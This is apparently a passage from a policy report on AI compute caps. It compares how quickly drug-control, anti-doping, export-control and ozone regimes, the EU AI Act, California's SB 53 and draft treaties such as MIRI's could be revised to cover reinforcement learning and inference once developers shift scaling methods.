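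Producers also moved to other classes of opioids. *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)*, a study of Australian deaths, associates the American and Chinese fentanyl controls with the rise of other opioids, now most commonly nitazenes. After China controlled nitazenes in July 2025, laboratories found more orphines, another such class. UNODC (2026) regards this as consistent with producers switching to uncontrolled drugs. But cychlorphine, the most common orphine, had been spreading since 2024, so the Chinese control may have sped up the switch but did not start it.

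Class-wide control therefore seems to work against small variations, but less well against a substitute that does the same job differently. A cap on RL would probably have the same weakness. It could cover many versions of RL without further revision, but a developer could still turn to inference.

#### Catching harmless substances

Some substances in a controlled class may be harmless or useful. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues in *When it comes to fentanyl-related substances, testing—not classwide scheduling—could save lives* that the US classwide control hinders research and makes too many people criminals. It wants officials to test each substance instead. Members heard at a hearing in the US House of Representatives (2021) that more than a hundred civil rights groups had raised similar concerns, partly because the control exposed more people to mandatory prison sentences.

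The administration proposed keeping the whole class under the strictest controls, with a quick way to move out any substance that turned out to be less dangerous. Officials would start with a broad rule and make exceptions as evidence arrived, which reverses the usual order. This has an advantage for a fast-moving technology, since delay leaves too much controlled instead of too little. But the exceptions have to come quickly, and Wassenaar's members were slow to make theirs to the entry on intrusion software.

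### Doping's yearly list

Sport has a faster and broader system than any of these. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which governments and sports bodies run jointly, revises its list of banned substances at least once a year. It normally publishes the new list by October and applies it from January. Governments that have joined UNESCO's anti-doping convention then have 45 days to object, and they can block the revised list only if two-thirds of them object. Otherwise, it takes effect 45 days after notice of approval for every government that did not object.

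Many entries also ban substances similar to the listed ones in chemical structure or biological effects. A clause of this kind covered THG, a steroid that a chemist had designed to escape drug tests. In June 2003 a coach sent American officials a syringe containing it. No list named THG, but eight months later, in February 2004, British athletics officials banned the sprinter Dwain Chambers for two years because THG was related to prohibited steroids. They did not have to revise the list first. Detecting THG was the hard part, because laboratories could not test for it until they had a sample.

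The reference to effects covers a substitute that does the same job even if its structure is new, which avoids the main weakness of class-wide drug laws. An AI agreement could similarly cap RL "and methods with similar effects on capability". Developers would object that they could not tell in advance whether a new method counted. Athletes can avoid violations by staying away from unfamiliar drugs, but a developer whose business is finding new methods cannot avoid them all. A technical body could tell developers whether a method counted before a training run began, but only if they were willing to describe the method to it.

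Quick revision can also be unfair. In September 2015, WADA announced that it would ban the heart drug meldonium from January. By mid-April, well over a hundred athletes had tested positive. WADA then acknowledged that it did not know exactly how long the drug stayed in the body, and it allowed athletes with low concentrations to argue that they had stopped taking it before the ban began. Governments tolerate such mistakes partly because the list restricts athletes rather than governments. They would be less forgiving of a mistake that halted their leading company's training run.

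### Loosening by vote and by deadline

A procedure that makes it easier to tighten a limit usually makes it easier to loosen one too. In December 2020, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs removed cannabis from the strictest schedule of the 1961 treaty by 27 votes to 25. The WHO had recommended the change, but a similar majority could have ignored its advice. Under an AI cap, companies that expected to profit from a higher limit would keep pressing for one. The parties could guard against this by requiring a larger majority to loosen a cap than to tighten it, but then mistakes like the intrusion software entry would be harder to correct, and cautious states might refuse to join.

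A limited term is another way to keep an agreement flexible. Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, argues that states unsure how an agreement will affect them may accept a limited term and renegotiate when they know more. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a 25-year term, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely.

The American control on fentanyl-type substances shows the risk that a temporary measure will lapse before a permanent one replaces it. The control began as a temporary order in 2018 and became permanent only in July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). In between, Congress had to extend it about half a dozen times, and missing one deadline would have ended the class-wide control. If a temporary cap on a new AI method could lapse in the same way, any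 state that wanted to use the method would only have to prolong the talks until the cap expired. The parties could remove that incentive by keeping the temporary cap in force until they agreed on a replacement.

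## How AI laws and draft AI agreements provide for revision

States have not agreed on an AI cap, so nobody has had to revise one. But the EU and California have put compute thresholds into law, and researchers have drafted agreements in enough detail to test them against recent changes in AI. Both laws and the most detailed draft already count compute used for reinforcement learning (RL) as well as pretraining, but not compute used to run a finished model (inference). Officials could change the numerical thresholds fairly quickly under the EU's law and almost at once under the draft, but adding inference would be harder under either.

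### The EU's threshold and what counts towards it

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. Regulators presume that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about a quarter of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The Act does not prohibit models for exceeding this threshold.

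The European Commission's *Article 51* also allows the Commission to add a model by decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. If a developer gained capability with little training compute, the Commission could use this power without first changing the threshold. Like the nuclear suppliers' catch-all provision, the power works case by case.

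The Act refers only to the total computation used for training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) added detail in July 2025. Developers must count all compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters, including pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Compute used for RL counts because RL updates the parameters. The reference to synthetic data suggests that developers must also count the compute a model uses to generate attempts during RL. Compute used to answer customers' questions doesn't count, because it doesn't update the parameters.

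The Commission can change the threshold by adopting a delegated act, a regulation it makes under powers the Act gives it. The wording on ai-act-law.eu mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. After adoption, the European Parliament and the member states have three months to object under Article 97, and can extend that by another three. A new threshold could therefore take effect three to six months after adoption, compared with about eight months for a Montreal adjustment.

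The European Commission has not yet needed to revise its compute threshold quickly. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the Commission aims to keep singling out the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing. That aim is a reason to raise the threshold as compute becomes cheaper, but in September 2026 the threshold was still 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

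It is less clear whether a delegated act could extend the rules to inference compute. The Commission can amend the existing thresholds and add to the benchmarks and indicators used to judge capability. It might present inference compute as a new indicator, but developers could object that this is a new obligation, which only Parliament and the member states can create.

The Commission can revise its guidelines without any of these steps. In a working paper earlier in 2025, it proposed treating models trained with more than 10²² FLOP as general-purpose, as the law firm Orrick records in *EU Commission* (2025). The final guidelines raised that figure to 10²³. Orrick expects the guidelines to keep changing with the technology. However, they are not binding, and the EU's courts decide what the Act means.

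One rule in the guidelines fits RL badly. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Neither the RL behind DeepSeek's R1 nor Nvidia's much smaller run on Llama would have reached that threshold, and a company that did reach it would only have to document its own changes. The Commission wanted to spare the many firms that make small adaptations, but compute is a poor measure of how much an adaptation matters.

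### Two American thresholds

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department could update that threshold without going to Congress, so the rule was easier to revise than the EU's. It was also easier to abolish, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, uses the same number. Lawmakers answered the question about RL by defining the total to include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification by the developer, but not inference for customers. Most of the law's duties concern transparency, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents.

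From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can change it. If lawmakers acted on the first recommendation within the year, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. They may have reason to act, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP and, if that figure includes RL, fell below the definition's threshold in the law's first year.

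*Beyond Training*, the September 2026 survey that found no duties on inference, compared the EU's Act, the revoked American order and a British code that is not law. This small sample leaves out California, but California's threshold does not count inference either. The survey also explains why inference would be harder for regulators to supervise than training. A cloud company can check the identity of a few customers who book large clusters for months. But inference consists of many small requests, often generated by software, and monitoring them intrudes on users' privacy, unlike monitoring a training run.

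### Eight draft agreements compared

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four focus on verification and leave the thresholds open. The other four are Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the MIRI draft.

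| Proposal | Prohibits training above | Licenses or monitors training above | Separate rule for post-training | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – | – |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Prohibited above 10²³ FLOP | Monitoring above the speed of 16 H100 chips |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence for modifications that increase capability | Prohibited above 10¹⁹ FLOP a second, licence above 10¹⁷ |
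| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | Prohibited above 10²⁰ FLOP a second, licence above 10¹⁸ |

The compute limits in the four prohibitions differ by up to a factor of 1,000. Two of them would have stopped Meta from training Llama 3.1 405B, and the other two would have allowed Meta to use 26 times as much compute as it did.

Only two proposals have a separate rule for post-training. A proposal with a blank in that column may still cover RL, since a broad definition of "training" would include it. MIRI's rule is a numerical threshold, which someone has to lower when methods improve. Miotti and colleagues would require a license for any modification that makes a model more capable, however little compute it takes. Their rule would have covered Nvidia's low-compute RL run without revision, but regulators would have to judge the effect of a modification, perhaps before anyone had made it.

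Limits on computing speed apply whatever the chips are doing, so in principle they restrict RL and inference as much as pretraining. Miotti and colleagues' limit of 10¹⁹ operations a second corresponds to about 10,000 H100 chips, fewer than Meta used for Llama. At that speed a developer would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so the speed limit would constrain it long before the limit on total compute did. A company could still spread inference over several sites, each below the limit, unless the rules applied to their combined speed.

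### What the MIRI draft counts

Scher and colleagues wrote a full treaty text with commentary. Besides the two prohibitions, it requires American and Chinese inspectors to be on site for any training run above 10²² FLOP and to approve the run in writing. They would also check that the developer used only techniques on an approved list. MIRI estimates that a run at the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $1 million.

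The draft defines a "training run" as any process that adjusts an AI's parameters by a search or learning method, including pretraining, fine-tuning, RL and self-play. Kaplan predicts that developers might respond to a limit on pretraining loss by moving ordinary pretraining into the RL stage. They would gain nothing by doing this under the draft, because the definition covers both.

The lower limit on post-training is mainly for models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had released the weights of many of them. No treaty can recall released weights, so Scher and colleagues would let people keep using those models but restrict further training. To deal with one kind of re-measuring in advance, the draft would have developers count either the operations they performed or the equivalent in 16-bit numbers, whichever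 was higher, so using one-bit parameters would not lower a model's count.

The draft's limits apply to each run, and it has no rule for adding successive runs together. A developer could propose ten RL runs on one model, each just under 10²³ FLOP, and use nearly 10²⁴ FLOP in all. Either country's inspectors could refuse to approve the later runs if they noticed the growing total, but a limit on the combined compute of a model's runs would apply even if they didn't.

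### Who could change the MIRI draft

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A technical body under a Director-General would run it day to day.

| What changes | Who decides | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research, if delay poses a security risk | The Director-General | At once, for 30 days; both the United States and China must then approve |
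| Technical definitions and verification methods | The technical body, subject to a veto by either country | No fixed period |
| The purpose of an article, or how the agreement is governed | The United States and China, by consensus | As soon as they agree |

Other parties could recommend amendments but would have no vote on them, and the draft does not require anyone to ratify them. In principle, two governments could change the scope of the whole agreement in a day. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that an agreement is most flexible when few parties have to consent. They expect other powerful states to seek seats on the council, and each new seat would add a veto. Governments without a seat would have to accept obligations that others could rewrite. The parties to the Montreal Protocol accepted this only for chemicals already on the list, and only with a vote of their own.

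The Director-General's emergency power is faster than anything in the older regimes, but a change made under it can lapse, like the temporary American control on fentanyl-type drugs. This can happen if a country that prefers the old limit withholds its approval. The draft does not bar the Director-General from reissuing a change that has lapsed, but the council can dismiss the Director-General.

The power also covers only numbers and research boundaries. An emergency order could lower the limit on post-training overnight, but it could not broaden the definition of "training run".

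Scher and colleagues propose that all parties meet for a review every three years, but accept that the interval may need to be shorter. The 26 months from o1-preview to OpenAI's publication of its loss figures would fit between two reviews.

### Testing the draft on three changes

The draft agreement would have covered the 2024 shift to larger RL runs without amendment, because DeepSeek's RL training for R1 used about six times the draft's limit on post-training compute.

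Training runs that use less compute are harder to control. Nvidia's RL run on Llama took about 10²³ FLOP, right at the limit, so a developer could do a very similar run if the inspectors agreed. Microsoft used less than 10²⁰ FLOP for Phi-4-reasoning, under a hundredth of the level at which monitoring starts. The Director-General could lower the thresholds far enough to cover such a run, but sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, could perform 10²⁰ operations in under two hours.

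Companies could keep running existing models under the draft, and no clause limits how long a model may reason or how many answers it may try. Companies could therefore still get the gains that Ord estimated from extra inference.

Inspectors would monitor how companies used their chips, but only to make sure that inference was not disguised training. The technical body could slow the chips or the links between them for that purpose. Using that power to ration inference would change the article's purpose, and such a change requires an amendment by both countries.

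The draft also restricts research, but its text and commentary differ on the scope. The commentary describes a ban on work on better algorithms for inference as well as training. The article lists improvements to "methods for training", although the list is not exhaustive. A separate definition of "methods used to create frontier models" excludes techniques such as prompting that leave the parameters unchanged, but none of the operative articles uses the term. The technical body could change the boundaries of the research ban to include inference methods, and the Director-General could do so overnight. That would stop new methods without limiting the ones companies already had.

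Scher and colleagues left inference unrestricted partly because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to speed up AI research much by themselves. They warned that once models could, controls would have to cover inference too, which would require more invasive checks. METR's findings on how far AI has sped up Anthropic's research suggest that models have reached this point or are close to it.

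If someone found a method that needs few AI chips, the legal difficulty would depend on the method. For a much more efficient way to train neural networks, the draft's definition of a "training run" would still apply, and the Director-General could lower the thresholds. But the draft defines parameters as part of a neural network, so a system that learned in some other way might not involve a training run at all. Only the research ban and the general prohibition on developing superintelligence would then cover it.

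Enforcement would be the larger problem in either case. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They would reach the post-training limit of 10²³ in about 73 days, though a model as large as Llama would be awkward to train on so few chips. If a dangerous system needed only 10²² FLOP, the parties would have to find and monitor much smaller clusters.

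*How to Catch a GPU* suggests that inspectors could not find all the chips that a stricter limit would cover. A program that looks for data centres in satellite images found all those in its sample above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. A facility with 100 chips fits in a shipping container and looks much like ordinary air conditioning equipment from outside. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners, and the survey's rough guess is that about a million would remain unaccounted for after a fuller search. Even if the Director-General could quickly halve the permitted cluster size, inspectors could not apply the new limit to chips they had never found.

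For this reason Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes training much more efficient, so that methods change more slowly and the caps need less revision. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress in one step. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. The strategy is most plausible for large projects, since the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, whom inspectors could interview. The commentary admits that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a different approach unnoticed.

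### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

A rule can also depend on what a company does with a model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for American legislation, including a "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI. According to the details quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a company that develops a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

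This rule applies in the same way whether the new capability came from pretraining, RL or longer inference. Lawmakers would not have to change the rule's scope when developers changed their scaling method, and the agency could tighten it by changing the number of days.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. It also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Critics think the wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models might be enough for AI to reach a critical level, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

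Two forecasts give similar results, but both use the AI Futures Project's model, so they do not confirm each other. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that superintelligence would arrive 126 days later, or 37 days later with Anthropic's 14-day wait. The effect is small in the model because researchers keep using the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. A delay of 126 days is about half as long as a Montreal Protocol adjustment takes to enter into force.

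A company might also find ways around the wait. It could improve its models in steps too small to count as "significantly greater", and Lifland calls it generous to assume that the rule would apply to every small improvement. If the wait began only when training ended, a company could keep a model in RL for months and use unfinished versions for research. Drafters could start the wait at first internal use instead, but someone would have to check when that use began. Amodei wants independent evaluators inside the companies with roughly the access that employees have. An American agency could probably require this of American companies. China would have to admit such evaluators to its own companies if the rule became part of a treaty.

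Lifland prefers caps on the compute that companies use for AI research and development. The caps would cover inference by AI systems doing research, the part that matters most for the speed of progress, but inspectors would have to distinguish research from ordinary work for customers.

### Acting alone and acting together

A single government can act much faster than any of these procedures allow. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic had restored them by 1 July, 19 days later. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that an executive order that same month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

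The department did not need a threshold or a definition of training, because it acted against particular existing models. But other developers could not tell from a published rule what would bring the same treatment. The action also did not restrain developers in China. In an international agreement, such powers would be most useful as a temporary measure, letting a government close a gap at home while the other parties decided whether to follow.

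Governments are still far from an agreement that would need revising. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI, which Britain will pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The list does not include a limit on compute, and other governments have not yet negotiated a text. The United States and China have taken a smaller step, towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. Scher and colleagues' plan begins with measures like these and reaches a binding agreement only in its fourth stage.

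## Would a pretraining-only cap have been revised in time?

Suppose a pretraining-only cap had been in force since 1 January 2024, with every state that hosts a leading AI developer among its parties. The gap became public in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, which was trained with reinforcement learning (RL) that the cap would not have covered. With ordinary delays, the fastest lawful procedure would have brought RL under the cap in June 2026, 21 months later. By then DeepSeek had published a working version of the method, xAI had raised RL to roughly the scale of pretraining, and OpenAI had relied on it for its main model.

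### Six procedures and one gap

The calculation applies each regime's procedure and timetable to a pretraining-only cap, even where the regime regulates something else. Wassenaar and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, for example, control exports, so neither could limit what a developer does within its own country.

In the earliest case, a state submits a proposal on the day o1-preview appears, the other states accept it at the first realistic opportunity, and the remaining steps take the shortest time on record. In the typical case, a state submits the proposal in April 2025, seven months after o1-preview, which matches the delay between the Salisbury attack and the proposal to list Novichok agents. The other states also accept it the first time they consider it, but the remaining steps take their usual time.

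Each sum in the table lists, in order, the months needed for noticing and proposing, deciding, entry into force and national implementation. For the treaties, the last figure is zero because governments can write their rules during the waiting period. Dates may be off by a month because of rounding.

| Procedure | Earliest | Typical | Could states have used it to add RL? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft's emergency power | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 (September 2024) | 7 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 7 (April 2025) | No |
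| Chemical Weapons Convention annex change | 0 + 3 + 9 + 0 = 12 (September 2025) | 7 + 5 + 9 + 0 = 21 (June 2026) | Yes, if an annex listed the capped stages |
| Montreal adjustment | 0 + 14 + 7 + 0 = 21 (June 2026) | 7 + 7 + 8 + 0 = 22 (July 2026) | No |
| Wassenaar update | 0 + 15 + 0 + 4 = 19 (April 2026) | 7 + 8 + 0 + 11 = 26 (November 2026) | Yes, unless a member objected |
| Montreal amendment | 0 + 14 + 19 + 0 = 33 (June 2027) | 7 + 7 + 25 + 0 = 39 (December 2027) | Yes, for states that ratified |
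| Nuclear supplier update | 0 + 9 + 0 + 14 = 23 (August 2026) | 7 + 14 + 0 + 20 = 41 (February 2028) | Yes, unless a member objected |

Much of the delay comes from waiting for annual meetings. A Montreal Protocol proposal needs six months' notice, so one from September 2024 would have missed that autumn's meeting and waited until November 2025. Wassenaar's experts had nearly finished their year's work by September, so the earliest decision there would have come in December 2025. The nuclear suppliers usually meet around June, and a proposal from April 2025 would probably have waited for the 2026 meeting. The chemical weapons procedure is quicker partly because it needs a full conference only if a party objects.

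Two of the fastest procedures could not lawfully have been used to extend the cap to RL. One of them, the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure, applies only to "controlled substances", and RL would have been like a chemical that the parties had never listed.

MIRI's draft covers RL from the start, so this test uses a hypothetical version that defines a "training run" as pretraining only. The Director-General could have lowered the pretraining limit overnight but could not have widened the definition. Under Scher and colleagues' proposed procedures, adding RL could count either as a new definition, which the technical body can adopt, or as an amendment. The United States and China would first have had to agree on which it was, but this would hardly have delayed them if both wanted the change.

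All the typical dates assume no opposition. If a party had objected to an annex change, as Russia did over Novichoks, the change would have taken effect in the first week of December 2026. CSIS's upper estimate of three years for adding a technology at Wassenaar would put the decision in December 2027 and European rules in November 2028. The HFC amendment took even longer. Delegates first considered a proposal for one in 2009, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, and the amendment took effect more than nine years later. An equally long process beginning at the November 2025 meeting would end in January 2035.

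### What developers had done by those dates

Only a revision under the emergency power could have taken effect before DeepSeek released R1, four months after o1-preview. A later revision could still have limited the use of R1's published method in frontier models.

RL reached rough parity with pretraining 10 to 15 months after o1-preview, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in that period, at 11 months. An annex change could have arrived within the same 10 to 15 months if a state had proposed it immediately. On the typical timetable, an annex change would have come 6 to 11 months after parity, and a Wassenaar update 11 to 16 months after parity. A Montreal amendment or a nuclear supplier update would still be unfinished in December 2026.

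The typical proposal would itself have been late. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the same month the imagined state submits its text. Lorica attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to RL. Delegates would have begun discussing whether RL mattered when a commercial model had already provided evidence that it did.

A state that applied an RL limit in June 2026 would have been late, but it could still have stopped new training runs above the limit, and data-centre owners could have used their chips for something else. By then, though, GPT-5 had been on the market for ten months, and Anthropic's progress had also accelerated, possibly because of RL. Governments would probably have had to leave existing models in service, so the limit would have restricted only further gains from RL.

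### Changing the assumptions

The next table gives the typical result, in months after o1-preview, under two more favourable assumptions. A negative number means the change would have applied before o1-preview came out.

| Procedure | Base case | Gap noticed a year earlier | National rules immediate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft's emergency power (not lawful for RL) | 7 | −5 | 7 | −5 |
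| Chemical Weapons Convention annex change | 21 | 9 | 21 | 9 |
| Montreal adjustment (not lawful for RL) | 22 | 10 | 22 | 10 |
| Wassenaar update | 26 | 14 | 15 | 3 |
| Montreal amendment | 39 | 27 | 39 | 27 |
| Nuclear supplier update | 41 | 29 | 21 | 9 |

#### A year's warning

If the gap had been noticed in September 2023, every revision would have come twelve months earlier. An annex change would have come a month before Grok 4, and a Wassenaar update just before the latest date estimated for parity. A year's warning is conceivable because OpenAI had reportedly begun training reasoning models by then, though outsiders did not know.

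Watching capability scores would not have given that warning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, but Epoch could find the break only from the scores of later models. A duty to report would have worked better. Under the MIRI draft, developers must hand over their training code, data and a compute estimate before any run above 10²² FLOP. Inspectors reading that code would have seen RL being scaled up before customers did. This would help in a pretraining-only agreement only if the reporting duty were broader than the cap.

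#### Immediate national rules

Writing national rules in advance would save 11 months at Wassenaar and 20 at the Nuclear Suppliers Group. This is probably the easiest improvement, since governments can draft a regulation while the experts are still discussing the entry. It would save no further time for the treaties, because the calculation for them already assumes that national rules are written in advance.

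#### Two states deciding

If the United States and China had been the only parties, they could have revised the cap without an annual meeting or anyone else's ratification. If they had taken 90 days, as the chemical weapons organisation's Council did over Novichoks, an RL limit proposed in April 2025 would have applied from July, the month Grok 4 came out.

But two governments can also take years to agree. Scher and colleagues note that the START treaty on nuclear arsenals followed nine years of intermittent talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, and entered into force three years after it was signed. START settled far more than a single limit, so it is a poor guide to how long a simple revision would take. It does show that even when no other country has a veto, the two that remain are the hardest to overcome.

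The coverage would also have been narrower. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States and China without global enforcement would fail once the next closest developer caught up, likely in a couple of years. Several of the procedures in the table take about that long. The two governments could therefore have revised the cap between themselves first and used the time to bring in everyone else.

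#### A second revision in 2026

OpenAI's loss fell faster from February 2026, which would have called for a lower limit on pretraining. A Montreal-style adjustment could lawfully have made that change.

Outsiders could not see how large the change was until Pachocki published the figures on 22 November 2026. A proposal submitted the next day would meet the notice period for the autumn 2027 meeting and could take effect in about June 2028. At the pace Cotra and Denain estimated for 2026, loss would fall by about 0.25 in those 19 months. That is five to eight times the gap between OpenAI's best internal model and the level at which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities. If gw is right that OpenAI was working through a backlog, the fall will slow and this projection is much too steep. Even at a quarter of the pace, loss would pass the level Pachocki identified before the new limit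 applied.

The two revisions would also have overlapped. On the typical timetable, none of the lawful procedures would have finished adding RL by February 2026. Delegates would have been negotiating a limit on RL while the pretraining limit was becoming too loose, and a state that objected to either change could have delayed both.

### Crisis speed

Most of these delays occurred in ordinary years, and governments can negotiate faster after a shock. The port security rules of 2002 and the nuclear suppliers' dual-use list each took only about 13 months to negotiate.

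Shocks shortened these negotiations but not the waiting periods that followed. The port security rules still took 34 months from the attacks of September 2001 to entry into force. At that pace, a revision of the cap triggered in September 2024 would enter into force in July 2027, only five months earlier than at the pace of a typical Montreal amendment.

Governments acting separately can be quicker, though Spain's export controls of May 2023 came 15 months after Russia invaded Ukraine. A company deciding for itself is faster still. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing AI, a second one announced that Anthropic had adopted its 14-day wait.

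Given this objection, the treaty dates should be some months earlier, and a coalition's dates might move by more. But the objection applies only if governments see an emergency. Many people welcomed o1-preview as a new product, and no government treated its launch as an emergency.

### How a cap would change the developers' timetable

The AI dates come from a world with no cap, and a cap would have changed them. Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining to push developers towards RL. They would have had chips and staff that they could not use for larger pretraining runs. But a strict cap would also have left them with weaker pretrained models to improve.

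A factor of two in either direction shows how much this matters:

- If developers had moved twice as fast, parity would have come after 5 to 8 months. Even an immediate proposal to change an annex would have taken effect too late.
- If they had moved half as fast, parity would have come after 20 to 30 months. An annex change at 21 months or a Wassenaar update at 26 might then have been in time, while a Montreal amendment at 39 and a nuclear supplier update at 41 would still have been late.

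No experiment settles whether the faster or the slower case is closer to the truth. The faster case seems more likely for a cap near the 2024 frontier, because developers would have kept good pretrained models but lost the main alternative use for their compute, larger pretraining runs. The slower case seems more likely for a cap far below that frontier.

Developers' expectations could also matter. A company that expected governments to limit RL soon might avoid building products around it, or it might rush to build them so that closing the gap would hurt more customers.

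### How little two shifts can show

The record contains one clear change of scaling method and one doubtful one, which is weak evidence about when the next will come. A rough calculation assumes that changes arrive randomly and independently at a constant average rate. If two occurred in the 35 months from January 2024 to early December 2026, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap between changes runs from about 5 months to 12 years. If only the clear change counts, the upper end is more than a century. People also chose to study this period because a change happened in it, which makes changes look more frequent than they are.

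So the dates can show whether one particular gap would have closed in time, but they are little help in estimating how often an agreement would face another. Relying on them could also overstate the damage from a late revision. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that if the gains from scaling up RL stop soon, they will have brought later progress forward only once, by less than a year. In that case the parties would have missed a single jump, and a cap revised in 2026 or 2027 could still have restrained what came after. If RL kept growing, the same delay would do more damage every month.

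### Better drafting in 2023

Perhaps nobody competent would have written a pretraining-only cap. RL was an old technique, and AlphaGo Zero had shown what it could do with enough compute. The EU's AI Act, which lawmakers finished before o1-preview was released, refers to the computation used for training, and that wording turned out to include RL.

However, officials did make the narrower assumption elsewhere. Caputo wrote in January 2025 that the United States, the EU, Britain and China were all preparing or revising frontier AI rules, largely on the assumption that progress would come from scaling up pretraining. The EU's drafters only needed to choose a general word, even if they did not foresee the growth of RL.

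With the word "training" in the treaty, the time needed to cover RL falls from 21 months or more to zero. This is the largest improvement in any of the tests, and it takes no further effort once the text is in force. It would not have closed the whole gap in September 2024, because part of o1-preview's gain came from reasoning for longer when it answered, and a cap on "training" does not limit inference. To cover inference as well, the parties would have had to choose from the same table of procedures as for RL.

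Scher and colleagues wrote after o1-preview, but they still warn that an innovation making much better use of inference or fine-tuning could arrive with little notice and put the agreement at risk.

### Limits on chips or total compute

A limit on all the compute a developer uses, or on the speed of its chips, would apply to both RL and inference, so the parties would not have had to add anything in 2024. When they did need a revision, they could lower the limit instead of adding a new category. Under Montreal's rules, this would cut the typical revision time from 39 months to 22, and the revision would bind every party at once.

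The parties would then have to lower the limit often. If efficiency tripled each year, a fixed limit would allow about 12 times as much effective compute by December 2026 as it did when o1-preview came out. During a 22-month adjustment, the effective compute allowed would grow about 7.5-fold. They could write a schedule of cuts into the original text, as the ozone parties did with their phase-outs, but they would have to guess the rate.

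Recent evidence suggests efficiency may matter more than the schedule would allow for. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks gains in compute efficiency account for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research and development. According to 机器之心, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run would not have restricted most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier.

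Chip limits also have a measurement problem. Scher and colleagues measure a cluster in H100-equivalents, by peak operations per second, and consider other features such as memory less important. That is reasonable for pretraining, but RL spends much of its time generating text, and the commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expects Nvidia's newer, more closely connected servers to improve RL's efficiency more than pretraining's. A developer could switch to those servers and get more RL from the same counted speed. The parties would not have had to add a category, but they would have to change the unit, as Wassenaar's members did when they gave up MTOPS.

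This is therefore a serious objection to a pretraining-only cap, but a weaker one to the general worry about slow revision. The broader limit would be harder to agree on in the first place, because it would also restrict customers' ordinary use of AI.

### Faster research

AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI, so the next method may reach parity faster than the 10 to 15 months RL took. If METR's estimates for Anthropic applied to the whole industry, the central estimate of a doubled pace would shorten that interval to 5 to 8 months. The low estimate of the speedup would shorten it to 9 to 14 months, and the high estimate to 3 to 5. Only the low estimate would leave enough time for an annex change, and only if a state proposed it almost immediately.

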